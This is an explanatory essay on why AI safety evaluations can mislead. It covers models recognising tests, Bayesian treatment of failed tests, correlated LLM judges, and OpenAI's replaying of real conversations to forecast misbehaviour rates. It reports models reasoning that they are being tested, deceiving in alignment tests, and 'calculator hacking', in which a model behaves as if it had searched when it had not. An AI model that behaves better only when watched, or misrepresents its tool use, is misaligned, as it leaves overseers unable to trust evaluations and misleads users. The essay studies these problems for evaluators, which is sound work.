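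Whether real models fail in such blocks is an empirical question. Failures can cluster, as in the school maths templates where most of one model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. But Wu and colleagues point out that the theorem covers a broad class of programs and that narrower classes can be testable. One such class is programs that check whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. A wrong program of this kind disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the mistake about once in a million times. Nobody has shown that language models have a comparable structure that would make a hidden failure show up on other inputs.

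### Models that recognise tests

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured how easily a model can distinguish tests from ordinary use. The researchers showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

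A model that can recognise a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question, may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. They used two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from the other, compared with 0.018% in real use. These figures may be too low, since a model need not write down everything that influences its answer.

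*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that it was being evaluated for alignment. These samples contained less deception overall than the others. But Apollo Research found no consistent relationship between awareness and deception within individual test environments, and no longer considers the overall pattern clear evidence that the model behaved better because it had noticed the test.

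An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the model deceives 1% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in another, whether or not it notices the test. It notices the test in 80% of samples in the first environment and 10% in the second. With equal numbers of samples from both, the model still deceives in only 3% of the samples where it notices the test and in 17% of the rest.

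Other evidence points to a real effect. According to OpenAI, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. If an evaluator can't rule this out, a test that covers every topic that comes up in use may still represent very little of that use. If a model recognises every test and could behave in any way when it doesn't suspect one, then without further assumptions the rate of a behaviour in use could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Few people believe that current models are so unpredictable, but the tests themselves can't provide evidence that they aren't.

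### Failure and inability

An unsuitable test can also make a capable model look incapable, for example because of an unclear prompt, a broken tool or a strict answer format. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls these auxiliary factors and proposes averaging over them when judging a model's abilities.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If a model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time and a model without it would always fail, one failure lowers the evaluator's estimate to 9%. But suppose there is also a 50% chance that the prompt or tools are so unsuitable that even a capable model would always fail. A capable model then has a 55% chance of failing, and one failure lowers the estimate only to 35%.

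Repeating the test with the same set-up adds little evidence. Even ten failures leave the probability that the model can do the task at 33%, because an unsuitable set-up might have caused them all. Failures with five independently designed set-ups, each with the same 50% chance of being unsuitable, would lower it to about 5%. Evaluators should vary prompts and tools before they conclude that a model can't do something.

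The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of an unsuitable set-up, which the evaluator had to guess. According to *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, psychologists testing people have a better basis for such estimates because they know a good deal about attention, motivation and working memory. For language models, the corresponding factors include prompt format and how software divides text into tokens, and researchers understand their effects poorly.

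The paper concludes that behaviour often can't distinguish between competing accounts of *how* a model performs a task, and that evidence from the model's internals can do so more directly. This is a good reason to examine internals when the method matters, for example when predicting whether an ability will extend to new problems. It is less relevant when an evaluator only wants to know whether the model can complete a task, because one genuine success shows that it can, as in the simulated network attacks.

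### Judges that err together

Judges create a similar problem, because an evaluator usually sees only their labels, not the truth. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove that the labels alone are consistent with any true rate from 0 to 100%. A judge that ignored the content and flagged 30% of answers at random would produce the same results whatever share was harmful. Repeating the question or adding judges doesn't rule out such a judge. Nor does assuming that harmful answers are at least as likely as harmless ones to be flagged, because a random judge flags both at the same rate.

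An evaluator can narrow the range by checking some of the judge's labels against reliable ones. Suppose the judge flags a share w of answers, including at least a share a of the harmful ones, and correctly passes at least a share b of the harmless ones. The true rate then lies between

(w + b − 1)/b and w/a,

or between 0 and 100% where these limits fall outside that range. The upper limit assumes that every flag is correct and that the judge misses as many harmful answers as possible. For the lower limit, the judge misses none and raises as many false alarms as possible.

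Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 responses that experts had also labelled. The experts considered 65.0% of them toxic, and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. Comparing GPT-4's labels with the experts' supported minimum accuracies of 75.5% on toxic responses and 82.3% on the others. The true toxic rate is therefore bounded between 46.8% and 74.4%, a range that contains the experts' figure. The range is wide because the two accuracies are only minimums. If GPT-4's actual accuracies were known, the evaluator could calculate the true rate exactly.

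The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as judges. All three judges missed the same 14.2% of the toxic responses and wrongly flagged the same 4.3% of the others. Given their individual error rates, these shares would have been about 4.5% and 0.3% if their mistakes had been independent. Agreement between the judges was therefore much weaker evidence than independence would suggest.

Recording which judge gave each label still helps. If only the number of flags for each response were stored, the analysis would have to use the judges' average accuracy, and the range would widen to 30.8–78.8%. GPT-4 was by far the most accurate of the three judges, and counting its vote the same as Claude-2's discards that information.

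When a behaviour is rare, false alarms could account for every flag, as with the five harmful answers in 500. If a judge with GPT-4's minimum accuracies flagged 1% of answers, the true rate could be anything from zero to 1.3%. If the judge correctly passed at least 99.9% of harmless answers, the lower limit would rise to 0.9%. Applying GPT-4's figures to the tests that covered 90% of use would widen the overall range from 0.9–10.9% to 0–11.2%.

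The bounds also assume that the judge is at least as accurate on the new answers as on the ones used to check it. That is doubtful if the new answers come from another model or concern subjects the check left out. The evaluator then has the same problem with the judge as with the original model, because the judge's tests may not resemble its use.

### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to take test prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues start with conversations between users and an existing ChatGPT model, choose one of the user's messages at random and delete everything after it. They then have an unreleased model write the next answer. A language-model grader checks these answers for misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use. After the model's release, the same grader checks real conversations with it.

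The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI describes the forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, as pre-registered. The researchers fixed them before looking at the rates after release, but the forecasts included a change they made to the method after GPT-5.4 was already in use. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

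Replayed conversations resembled real use much more closely than conventional tests did, judging by how often GPT-5.2 showed awareness of being tested. On each of three measures of this awareness, its rate in replays was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is encouraging, but correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, since forecasts that were all exactly ten times too low would have a correlation of 1. Part of the correlation also arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which a developer could learn from the previous model.

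It is therefore more useful to compare replays with other forecasting methods. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, replays were right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. Those tests use real prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, so although each prompt is realistic, the set does not represent ordinary use.

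Replays did not clearly beat the simplest method, which predicts that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their average score was no better. They were more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Splitting the cases this way favours replays somewhat, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in the first group. A developer also doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, though a forecast is most useful for those that do.

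The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Both the model and the mix of conversations were then right, so any remaining difference from the observed rates had to come from the replay system. The replay system accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its effect the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

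This result is hopeful because developers can improve a replay system more easily than they can predict what users will ask. The researchers suspect that their software for generating answers differed from the product's, and they have since changed theirs. Only forecasts for later models will show whether the change removes the errors.

Both the forecasts and the observed rates are shares of answers that the grader flagged. If the grader consistently missed half of all misbehaviour, the two could agree perfectly and both be half the true rate. The comparison tests only whether replays predict what the grader will later flag, so the grader's accuracy needs a separate check.

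### What replays leave out

Conversations in which a model uses tools are harder to replay. An agent may edit files or send requests over a network, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use. In a trial with coding sessions from OpenAI's staff, a third model compared real and simulated versions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked this material, the figure was 11.6%. The trial shows that one model found the simulations hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that they predict behaviour correctly.

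OpenAI notes that companies usually can't share user conversations with independent researchers because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat instead, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons. Independent researchers could use WildChat to find large differences between models, but would probably miss small ones. WildChat also consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may work less well for other companies' products.

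Tests can miss rare events however realistic the prompts are. A replay of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in importance sampling.

Replays are also limited to what people asked an earlier model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users may start making requests that appear in no old conversation. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures inevitably come to light only after release, and describes a method for finding them from users' reactions. The method can limit the damage from a failure, but its findings come too late to inform the decision to release the model.

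The replayed ChatGPT conversations excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers acknowledge that their rates best represent the remaining conversations. If the excluded conversations hypothetically made up 20% of use, the observed 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 would be consistent with an overall rate anywhere from 28 per 100,000 to just over 20%. The top of that range is hardly believable, but to lower it, the developer must either make an assumption about the excluded conversations or sample them.
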